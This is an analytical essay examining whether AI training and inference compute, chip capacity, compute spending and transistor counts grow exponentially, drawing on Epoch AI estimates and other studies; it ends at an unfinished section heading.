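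Over seventy years, training compute has grown exponentially in stretches, but not at one constant rate. The factor by which it multiplied each year roughly tripled around 2010, and the factor for frontier models fell somewhat around 2018. Within each stretch, an exponential describes the data well.

### From GPT-3 to late 2026

Epoch AI checked its growth rates of fourfold and fivefold a year by extrapolating from GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, to project the training compute of later models. For the date of GPT-4, the rates give 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with an estimate of 2 × 10^25 for the model. For Google's Gemini Ultra, in December 2023, they give between 4 and 8 × 10^25, compared with an estimate of 5 × 10^25.

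This test is weaker than it looks because Epoch AI derived the growth rates partly from the models it was trying to predict. Using only data from before GPT-3, it would have had to choose between 3.2-fold a year, the rate for notable models, and 6.9-fold, the rate for frontier models. Those rates give predictions for GPT-4 ranging from about 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a ninefold range.

Newer models allow a fairer test of the published range of four- to fivefold growth a year. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, a July 2025 model from Elon Musk's AI company, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Starting from GPT-3, fourfold annual growth would give 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP by that date, and fivefold would give 1.1 × 10^27. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was about 4.3-fold a year, so the published range held for more than a year after the analysis.

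Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. This estimate is based on the top five language models at any time, while the earlier one used the top ten models of every kind. The earlier estimate of 4.2 falls within the new interval, so the rise to 5 is not evidence that growth has accelerated, especially since language models were still catching up with the frontier in early 2020. The new estimate does suggest that growth has not slowed further since 2018.

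That evidence may not cover 2026, though. Epoch AI updated its dashboard in November 2026, but it gives the total rise since 2020 as about 10,000-fold, which takes 5.7 years at fivefold a year. The trend line therefore seems to end in the second half of 2025. The record for the largest known training run has also hardly moved for some time. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI puts above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for it, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, is almost as high as its estimate for Grok 4. If the frontier had kept growing four- to fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest run by December 2026 would be between 3 and 5 × 10^27 FLOP, but nobody has announced a run that large.

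Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre, could handle such a run, since it could perform almost 4 × 10^27 operations in 90 days at a third of its full speed. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. *Slowdown After 2028* covers a longer period, comparing the roughly 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips planned for a site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. That is a 160-fold increase in FLOP/s, or about 3.55-fold a year.

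Both hardware figures are lower than fivefold, but they measure speed, and training compute is speed multiplied by time. Epoch AI separately estimates that the duration of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Multiplying 3.55 by 1.4 gives about 5.

Spending on compute has also grown rapidly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If each dollar also buys about 49% more computing every year, as it has for AI chips since 2023, the compute behind that spending grows about sixfold a year at Anthropic and 4.5-fold at OpenAI. These totals include the compute that serves customers, so they don't measure the size of any training run. But they do rule out the simplest reason for a stall, that the companies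 ran short of chips or money.

The lack of a new record for training compute may also be only weak evidence of a slowdown. After AlphaGo Zero, the record rose by only half in almost three years, and then fast growth resumed.

### Why other figures differ

Published growth rates for training compute range from about 1.35-fold to more than tenfold a year. They differ mostly because they are based on different sets of models and different statistics.

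*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a study of AI as an instrument of national power, reports the lowest figure. It found that median training compute rose 1.35-fold in 2025, using Epoch AI's notable models for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The same data give very different growth figures for other statistics and periods.

| Statistic for notable models | Growth 2023 to 2024 | Growth 2024 to 2025 | Average per year |
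|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 47.8-fold | 1.35-fold | 8.0-fold |
| Mean | 3.0-fold | 6.5-fold | 4.4-fold |
| Largest model | 0.76-fold | 13-fold | 3.2-fold |

The median depends heavily on how many small models are in the sample. The 65 models from 2023 included many small ones, the smallest trained with 5 × 10^16 FLOP, a tenth of what AlexNet used eleven years earlier. The 2025 sample has only 37 models, none below about 10^22 FLOP. The median's sharp rise in 2024 and very small change in 2025 probably reflect this difference in the samples more than any company's decisions. Neither year's median is much use for estimating how much compute the largest models need. Clancy and Naugle set aside the 47.8-fold jump as an effect of the arrival of large language models. They use the 2025 figure as one estimate of future growth, alongside an estimate of 2.4- to 3-fold a year based on hardware costs.

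*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that training compute grew 3.5-fold a year, based on a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the compute used for twelve frontier models, from AlexNet to the estimated largest runs of 2026. Its author rightly calls the slope fragile, since one small model, Google's BERT-Large of 2018, lowers it noticeably. A line through only the first and last points, at about 10^17 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, gives 4.75-fold a year. The AlexNet figure is also rough, since OpenAI's estimate is about five times higher, and the 2026 figure is below Epoch AI's estimate for a model released in 2025.

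A small sample can also err in the other direction. Epoch AI calculated that training compute for OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone grew 10.9-fold a year, with a confidence interval from 4.0 to 62.6.

Estimates from the larger datasets are much closer to each other. Training compute for notable models since 2010 grew 4.4-fold a year according to the 2022 analysis, 4.1-fold according to the 2024 analysis, and 4.4-fold according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database page from September 2025.

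### Estimating compute that companies do not publish

Few developers state how many operations a model took to train, so nearly every number in these datasets is an estimate. The two estimation methods OpenAI used in 2018 are still standard.

One method counts the arithmetic operations. Training AlexNet took 90 passes through 1.2 million images, with about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image on each pass. Each step counts as two operations, and the total triples because training also runs backwards through the network to work out how to correct it. The other method starts from the hardware. AlexNet's developers used two graphics chips for five to six days, each capable of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, and OpenAI assumed that the chips did useful work a third of the time. Both methods give about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value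 for modern systems, and within a factor of ten for those from before 2012.

In a language model, each parameter (an adjustable number) takes part in about one multiply-and-add step per token (a fragment of text), so the counting method gives a training total of about 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

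Meta published those two numbers, but many of its competitors don't publish theirs, so Epoch AI estimates their compute from other information. For GPT-4, it estimated the number of chips and the length of the training run. For Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, it divided the known cost of training by the rental price of chips. Anthropic said only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI inferred between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

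When even such clues are missing, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each of several benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates score to training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then reads off how much compute the model would have needed to get its score on each benchmark, and takes the median. To test this method, Epoch AI hid the true figure for each known model in turn and tried to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

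This method tends to overestimate the compute used to train new models, because developers learn to get better scores from the same compute. Epoch AI limits this bias by comparing only against efficient models, and it declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It rated its compute estimates as high-precision for nine, low-precision for 14 and speculative for ten, and it gave no number for eight of those ten. From benchmark scores, it estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates from the chips OpenAI probably had that the figure was possibly 3 × 10^26, almost five times as much.

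Errors of that size matter less for the growth rate than for any single model. If they are random, they mostly cancel out. If every recent estimate were five times too high or too low, frontier compute would have grown by a factor of about 4.7 or 5.9 a year, respectively, between 2010 and 2024, instead of 5.3. The same error has a larger effect on the growth rate since 2020 because the record is shorter, and the true factor could be anywhere from about 3.8 to 6.6 a year instead of 5. Even the lowest of these is rapid exponential growth. A slowdown within the past year or two would be harder to detect, because a fivefold error is as large as a whole year's growth.

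### Undisclosed runs and reinforcement learning

Omitting a model because nobody can estimate its training compute is worse than including a bad estimate. If the companies with the largest runs are also the most secretive, the largest known runs will fall behind the largest actual ones, and growth will seem to slow even if only disclosure has slowed. The record has been almost flat since February 2025, which is what one would expect either in that case or if companies had stopped making their largest runs much larger.

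Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers some evidence for the second explanation. It looks at why companies became more reluctant to do very large runs of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, yet it was not clearly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Companies were using a lot of their compute for experiments to find better training methods before they committed to another large run.

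Reinforcement learning also uses compute. In this later stage of training, a model attempts problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although developers also continue to train larger models. The operations used for reinforcement learning belong in a model's training compute, but outsiders find them hard to estimate because the formula based on parameters and tokens covers only pretraining, and developers often keep the amount of reinforcement learning secret. Epoch AI does not apply the benchmark method to models trained to reason at length, because the extra compute they use when they answer raises their scores.

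Epoch AI left AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of its preferred trend partly because those systems spent most of their compute generating their own practice data. Language models do much the same thing during reinforcement learning, when they generate thousands of attempts at a problem. If reinforcement learning comes to dominate training, there will be a stronger reason to include the AlphaGo systems in the main trend, which would strengthen the case for the lower estimates of growth since 2018.

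The final training run uses only part of the compute needed to develop a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five leading developers use, which may eventually make it possible to track research compute separately.

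Until then, the size of the largest run can overstate or understate the growth of a company's research compute when the company changes how it divides that compute. Suppose a company's research compute grew fivefold in a year, while the share that went to its final run fell from 10% to 5%. The largest run would grow only 2.5-fold, and a chart of training compute would show a sharp slowdown even though the company's research compute was growing as fast as before.

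## Has the compute used to run AI models grown exponentially?

Data on inference compute cover fewer years and have more gaps than data on training compute. A training run has an end, and outsiders can often estimate its total compute from the available evidence. Inference goes on continuously across many models and data centres, and companies rarely publish how many operations it takes. Researchers therefore rely on proxies: the capacity of AI chips in service, the number of tokens models process, and the money AI companies spend on compute. The chip data begin in 2022, and most of the token and spending figures are more recent.

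### Installed capacity

Epoch AI estimates chip sales from earnings reports, company disclosures and analyst coverage, and converts them into H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The estimates go back to 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google, and 2024 for the other designers it tracks (Amazon, AMD and Huawei), according to its documentation, *AI chip sales*.

By the end of 2025, these companies had delivered chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes that chips take three months to enter service, and so estimates that 16 million H100 equivalents were running, or about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

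Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, with estimates from January 2026, finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, but Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 3.3-fold and 2.5-fold figures are compatible because growth in total capacity lags behind growth in sales. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will slow towards the same rate, and that slowdown won't be a sign of saturation.

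Nvidia's quarterly sales, the longest series, have grown unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that they barely rose during 2022, from 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter to 77,000 in the fourth, then grew nearly sixfold to 450,000 by the fourth quarter of 2023. In the third quarter of 2024 they were 832,000, 2.4 times the figure a year earlier.

An earlier estimate of capacity growth turned out too low. A 2024 analysis by Dean estimated that the stock of AI-relevant compute grows 2.25-fold a year, with 1.35-fold growth from more chips and 1.65-fold from better ones. Kumar and Manning (2025) used this rate in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* to forecast how many models would cross the compute thresholds in European and American rules. At that rate, the stock grows about 26-fold in four years, compared with nearly 120-fold at 3.3-fold a year.

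The shortfall seems to come from the number of chips. Between the third quarters of 2022 and 2024, Nvidia's quarterly sales rose from about 221,000 AI chips to 1.07 million, or 2.2-fold a year, while the average chip became about 1.5 times as fast each year. Dean's figure for the improvement in chips was close, but the figure for growth in their number was far too low. The comparison is rough because it sets sales against a stock of chips and includes the surge of 2023. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Their total computing power doubled, so the increase in number again contributed more than the improvement in chips.

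### How much of the capacity runs models

Installed capacity includes chips used for training and experiments. Much of it is also used outside the best-known companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, less than 40% of the world's running total.

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later, and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to compute by assuming that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales that year, since OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips (*AI Chip Users Documentation*). The result is about 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, a 17-fold rise in two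 years.

OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025 and the rest for research and training. Inference had less than half in 2024, so it grew faster than total compute. If its share in 2024 was a third, OpenAI's inference capacity grew almost sevenfold in 2025, while total compute grew 4.5-fold. Moving the other half of its compute to inference would add only one doubling on top of the growth in total compute, and after that inference could grow no faster than the total.

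Kumar and Manning assumed a similar shift. In their forecast, training released models takes 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to inference and research experiments. They assumed total AI compute would grow 4.1-fold a year, so in 2027 the compute for training released models would grow about 3.1-fold and the compute for everything else about 4.8-fold.

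That forecast adds little evidence about inference, though. Kumar and Manning got the figure of 4.1 by averaging two growth rates, 3.4 and 6.3, giving the 3.4 three times as much weight and calling the weighting subjective. The 3.4 is Dean's 2.25 multiplied by a 1.5-fold yearly rise in the share of the stock that AI work uses. The 6.3 is the growth rate of total training compute among notable models from 2017 to 2023, which they extended to inference by assuming that the split between training and inference had stayed roughly constant.

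### Token counts

Google has published the longest series of token counts, though it consists of only a handful of announcements. In May 2025, Google said its products were processing 480 trillion tokens a month (quoted in Tunguz, *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*). It reported 980 trillion for June and 1,300 trillion a month by October. The latest figure in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from May 2026, is 1.2 billion tokens a second, or about 3,100 trillion a month.

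That is growth of about 6.5-fold from May to May. Measured from June 2025 instead, growth is only about 3.5-fold a year, because so much of the rise came in a single jump between May and June. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total* suggests that much of the jump may have come from reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. One of them, Gemini Flash 2.5, used about 17 times as many tokens as its previous version. Switching a product to such a model can therefore multiply its token count even if the number of users stays the same.

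Growth then slowed. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* noted that the count rose by a third between June and October. That pace would give about 2.3-fold growth a year. Between October and the following May, growth returned to roughly 4.5-fold a year.

Other token counts cover even shorter periods. Google's customers were sending its models 7 billion tokens a minute through its API in the third quarter of 2025 and over 10 billion in the fourth. Tunguz (2026) calculates that the later figure was 52 times the level of December 2024. Yet at the growth rate of that last quarter, usage would grow only about fourfold in a year. Microsoft said in April 2025 that its Foundry service had processed over 100 trillion tokens in a quarter, five times as many as a year earlier, and that half of them came in the final month.

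Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter worldwide, or about 5 billion a second. Epoch AI says both this total and Google's are growing about tenfold a year, but Google's announcements imply slower growth in its total for the year to May 2026.

### From tokens to operations

Inference takes about two operations per active parameter per token, a third of what training takes, because it needs no backward pass through the network. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token, which in many models are only a fraction of the total.

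Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Each token takes about 2 × 32 billion = 64 billion FLOP. If a model of this size served all of Google's 1.2 billion tokens a second, it would need 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, the full speed of about 78,000 H100s. Serving the worldwide total of 5 billion tokens a second would take 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Over a year, that is 10^28 FLOP, about 20 times the training compute of Grok 4.

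It is also only about 2% of the 16 million H100-equivalents in service. The true share must be higher, since chips never reach full speed and many popular models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. But even if the estimate is ten times too low, most of the world's AI capacity was either doing something other than processing these tokens or waiting for data. Growth in token counts is therefore weak evidence of growth in installed capacity, and vice versa.

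Tokens and operations can also grow at different rates. If the number of tokens grows tenfold while the average model's active parameter count halves, operations grow only fivefold. Companies don't publish the mix of models behind their token counts, so outsiders can't correct for this.

Longer inputs push the other way. A model relates each token to the ones before it, through a step called attention, and Epoch AI gives the extra operations per token as

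2 × (dₖ + dᵥ) × context length × heads × layers

where dₖ and dᵥ are the lengths of the lists of numbers that attention compares and combines, and heads and layers count the model's repeated parts. For a given model, only the context length changes. With 128,000 tokens of context, attention takes 16 times as many operations per token as with 8,000. Coding agents, which work on long tasks with little supervision, often have contexts that long. A growing share of agent use therefore raises the operations behind each token.

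The number of tokens that a given set of chips can produce also depends on how fast the chips can read data from memory. To write one more token with Kimi K2.6, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has to read about 500 gigabytes of parameters, which takes 0.87 milliseconds regardless of the number of users. Users served at the same time share each read, so a busier service can produce more tokens from the same hardware. In Epoch AI's model of the rack, with inputs of 8,000 tokens, output rises until about 870 users share the rack, after which arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

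Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists an index, published in November 2026, that rates chips for inference by memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, so counting only operations would miss much of the improvement.

### Spending on compute

Company accounts are probably the most reliable of these records, but they measure spending rather than computation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, is dated 26 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of the company's $16.3 billion revenue. Anthropic then spent more in the third quarter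 than in the first two combined. That is faster than its long-run growth of about fourfold a year, though one quarter is weak evidence that the growth rate has changed. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Neither company's total shows inference separately. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* separates research compute from other compute for only three companies, Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and its figures for Anthropic come from press reports that include the company's own projections. Spending is also an imperfect measure of compute use, because it rises when a shortage makes chips more expensive to rent, even if the number of operations doesn't.

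The largest figures are for promised spending and don't measure how much compute anyone has used. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower figure than *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, so their definitions must differ. Either sum would support years of further growth.

### Is the growth steady?

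| Proxy | Period | Annual growth factor | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity of AI chips sold | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3 | About 16 quarters |
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2024 to mid-2026 | 2.5 | About 10 quarters |
| OpenAI's capacity | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 4.1 | 3 year-end figures |
| Google's tokens | May 2025 to May 2026 | 6.5 | 4 announcements |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 2023 to late 2026 | 4 | Under 4 years of accounts |

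Every proxy has grown at least 2.5-fold a year, but none has grown by a constant factor. The record is too short to say much about what kind of curve they follow.

Chip sales offer the best chance of finding out whether this compute has grown exponentially. They rose about eightfold from early 2024 to mid-2026. If they had followed a cubic curve, annual growth would have slowed from about 3.7-fold to 1.9-fold over that period. Epoch AI sees some evidence of slowing since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. So the data since 2024 can't rule out even a low-degree polynomial.

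Neither this cubic nor the exponential fits once the earlier years are included. Nvidia's sales rose 8% between the second and fourth quarters of 2022. To match the growth since 2024, the cubic would have to start in late 2021, and it would then grow about sevenfold over those six months. An exponential growing 2.5-fold a year would have risen 58%. The chip market seems to have jumped to a much higher level when companies saw what ChatGPT could do, and no smooth curve with two constants describes that.

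The drop from sixfold growth in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since does not show that sales were in the middle of an S-curve. On a logistic curve, a fall that large would mean that sales had reached about half their ceiling by early 2025, the middle of the later period, and could only double from there. Growing 2.5-fold a year, sales passed that ceiling around the end of 2025 and kept growing. An S-curve with a ceiling 100 times higher would fit the same data well.

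Financing might limit the growth of AI compute before demand does. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's parent company Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings, 121% of the cash from its operations, and sold shares and debt to help cover the difference (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). However, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

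Some models of AI development assume that compute grows exponentially. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI, and writes installed compute as K₀ × eᵍᵗ with a doubling every six months, or fourfold growth a year. That rate matches the growth of OpenAI's fleet in 2024 and 2025 but is faster than the growth of the world total. The assumption affects Gan's result because compute that keeps growing during a pause lets a country that cheats catch up sooner.

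### Do efficiency gains raise or lower compute?

The price of getting a fixed level of performance from a language model has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, according to Epoch AI. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner et al., 2025) argues that companies will spend the savings on more computing. Economists call this a rebound effect, or Jevons' paradox, after Jevons' 1865 observation that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

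The argument requires demand to be elastic, meaning that use rises a lot when the price falls. If the elasticity is ε, a tenfold fall in price multiplies use by 10^ε. The effect on compute depends on why the price fell. When chips get cheaper, each answer still takes the same number of operations, so any increase in use raises compute. When better software produces the same answer with a tenth of the operations, use has to rise more than tenfold for compute to rise. In that case, people would ask for 20 times as many answers if ε = 1.3, doubling compute, but only five times as many if ε = 0.7, halving it.

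So far, use seems to have risen fast enough to outweigh the falling cost of compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) says total spending keeps climbing while that cost falls, and calls this a classic Jevons paradox. This suggests that demand is elastic, but it doesn't measure the elasticity, because models also became much more capable over the same period and people would have used them more even at a constant price.

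Wiesner and colleagues note that data-centre computation grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, about 26% a year, and that each earlier wave of growth, such as search or video streaming, slowed once its market matured. People have only so many hours to watch videos, for example. The researchers argue that reasoning models have no such limit, because a longer computation can always produce a better answer. They expect companies to use even a tenfold gain in hardware efficiency and a thousandfold gain in software efficiency to run more computation.

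Human attention probably no longer limits how much AI models are used. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch. That is about 700 million tokens each, far more than anyone could read. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month.

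The claim that demand has no saturation point is harder to accept. Wiesner and colleagues themselves say that performance improves with exponential investment in compute, so each further improvement takes several times as much compute as the one before. At some point, the next improvement will cost the buyer more than it is worth.

Buyers can also switch to cheaper models. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies resisting their AI bills in June, and quoted one person as saying that some open models are as good "without the price tag". A customer that switches to a model with a tenth of the active parameters cuts its compute use by about 90%, unless it then runs the model more. Epoch AI expects a compute shortage to push everyday users towards small models, which it expects will soon match today's best. It expects the largest models to go to work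 valuable enough to justify their price.

Anthropic's compute bill still rose steeply in the quarter after the backlash. But budgets may eventually limit the use of AI, as attention once limited the use of video. Some of Apple's software engineers are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens, or about $75,000 over a working year. That allowance is already the size of a salary, so it can't grow tenfold many more times unless the engineers' output grows too.

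## Does the number of transistors on a chip still grow exponentially?

Transistor counts have a much longer record than AI compute, and most people who quote them describe their growth as exponential, so they are an unlikely example of polynomial growth. The best evidence that they grow polynomially comes from a study of Intel's processors, which found that transistor density had recently been growing linearly. How far that finding supports the claim depends on which quantity "Moore's law" refers to, since people use the name for at least four.

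### What Moore observed

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory of the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components (transistors, resistors and so on) a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them. But a more complex circuit is also more likely to contain a defect, so beyond some number the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at 50 components. Moore wrote that this number had grown by "roughly a factor of two per year", expected that rate to hold for at least ten years, and predicted 65,000 components for 1975.

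Ten years later, Moore (1975) split this growth into its causes in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Annual doubling since 1959 implied that the most complex chips should have about 65,000 times as many components. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "circuit and device cleverness", such as wasting less chip area on wiring and insulation. Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, so growth would have to slow, and he wrote that by 1980 the new rate "might approximate a doubling every two years".

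His own figures make that a reasonable guess. Larger chips and finer lines together gave a 640-fold increase in 16 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* adds that his newer data included more microprocessors, which packed components less densely than memory chips. The version of Moore's law that people quote today was therefore a forecast that exponential growth would continue at half its earlier rate.

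### Count, density, cost and performance

Moore's breakdown also shows why the number of transistors on a chip and their density are different quantities. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a chip may now contain several, so:

transistors per chip = density × area of each die × number of dies

*Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) and *The real cost of sequencing* both present Moore's law as a statement about transistor density, although Moore's figures were for whole circuits. As long as chips get larger, density grows more slowly than the number of transistors per chip.

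A third quantity is the cost per transistor, which Moore expected to fall tenfold between 1965 and 1970, or 37% a year. In 1975 he reported that it had fallen several thousand-fold since the first integrated circuits, or roughly 40% a year. Chipmakers rarely publish their costs today, but selling prices give a rough idea. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) released between 2007 and 2025. The price of each year's fastest GPU rose by 22.7% a year. The number of transistors grew by 37% a year, from 681 million in the C870, the first GPU in the series, to 208 billion in the B300 of 2025. On those figures, the price per transistor fell by only about 11% a year. The cost of making a transistor may have fallen faster, since the price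 also covers memory and Nvidia's profit.

Chip performance, the fourth quantity, used to improve almost automatically as transistors shrank. Moore noted in 1965 that a smaller circuit could run faster for the same power per unit area, and Robert Dennard of IBM worked out the rule in 1974. If a transistor's dimensions and voltage all shrink by 30%, it switches about 1.4 times as fast, and it takes up half the area and uses half the power, so the chip gets no hotter. Zhang estimates that each new generation of processors gained about 40% in performance from higher clock speeds and another 41% from twice as many transistors, which together roughly doubled performance.

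Dennard scaling broke down around 2005 because transistors leak too much current at very low voltages. Clock speeds have risen very slowly since then. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put more processor cores on each chip, which helps only with work that can be divided among them.

Performance now depends heavily on what a chip's transistors are designed to do. According to Nvidia, its 2022 Hopper GPUs perform 34 trillion operations a second in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, while its 2026 Rubin GPUs perform 33 trillion with about four times as many transistors. In the 4-bit arithmetic that AI models can use when they answer questions, Rubin GPUs are five times as fast as the 2024 Blackwell GPUs, with only 62% more transistors.

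The cost of computing has fallen just as unevenly since the mid-2010s, when Nvidia began adding circuits for low-precision AI arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 41% a year over the whole period they study, so the cost of a 16-bit operation fell by 29% a year. On GPUs with few 64-bit units, 64-bit performance per dollar grew by only 4.9% a year. A researcher who simulates the weather in 64-bit arithmetic may reasonably feel that computing has almost stopped getting cheaper, even though its cost has fallen quickly for AI companies.

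### Six waves in Intel's chips

*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) tracks the densest product of each year from 1959 to 2013, using Fairchild chips for the early years and Intel processors for the modern ones. The number of transistors per chip grew much as Moore had found, doubling every 14 months at first and every 25 months later. Chip area was also growing, doubling every 8.3 years, so transistor density grew more slowly. It doubled every 17 months until 1972 and every 33 months from 1973.

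They then compared three curves for density using the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), which is similar to BIC in that lower scores are better. An exponential whose rate changes once scored −26, a sum of two logistic curves scored −40, and a sum of six scored −46. Taken at face value, these differences correspond to odds of about 1,100 to 1 for two logistic curves over the exponential, and 20 to 1 for six logistic curves over two.

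| Midpoint of wave | Years from 10% to 90% of the rise | Density at the end (transistors per mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 6.1 | 18 |
| 1972 | 5.5 | 350 |
| 1980 | 7.5 | 2,800 |
| 1991 | 5.3 | 31,000 |
| 1999 | 4.9 | 680,000 |
| 2008 | 9.5 | 8 to 10 million |

The densities here are converted from the logarithms that Burg and Ausubel report. Their central value for the last wave converts to about 9 billion transistors per mm², which is far outside its own confidence interval. It must be a misprint, so the table gives the interval instead.

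Burg and Ausubel write that density rose at least tenfold in about six years during each wave, then hardly grew for three years or more, although in their table the wave centred on 1980 managed only eightfold. They connect the waves to new technologies, including the planar transistor of 1959, silicon gates in the early 1970s, and lithography with deep-ultraviolet lasers in the 1990s. They also suggest that one reason for the pauses is that a company needs time to earn back what it spent on one technology before it pays for the next.

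The waves are consistent with exponential growth over longer periods. A tenfold rise every nine years, the average length of a wave, is the same pace as a doubling every 33 months. *The real cost of sequencing* similarly describes the computer industry's long exponential trends as a series of S-curves in which new technologies take over from old ones. Forecasting next year's chips would require knowing where the industry is in the current wave, but this matters much less over thirty years.

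The waves may also be less distinct than the scores suggest. Burg and Ausubel fitted six logistic curves, which need 18 constants, to at most 55 yearly values. They chose the starting values with an algorithm that searched for steep rises followed by at least four nearly flat years and favored flat stretches. Using only one company's best product is also likely to produce steps, because the company's density record does not change between manufacturing processes. Data from rivals that introduce their processes in other years would fill some of the gaps.

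Burg and Ausubel reject the exponential partly because its errors are autocorrelated, meaning the data stay above or below the line for years at a time. That is a good reason to distrust a fixed trend line. But Farmer and Lafond's random walk with drift, which has a constant average growth rate, also produces such long runs, and Burg and Ausubel didn't test it. Burg and Ausubel's data since 1999 also lie above the exponential, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that growth had fallen behind it.

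### How strong is the evidence for linear growth?

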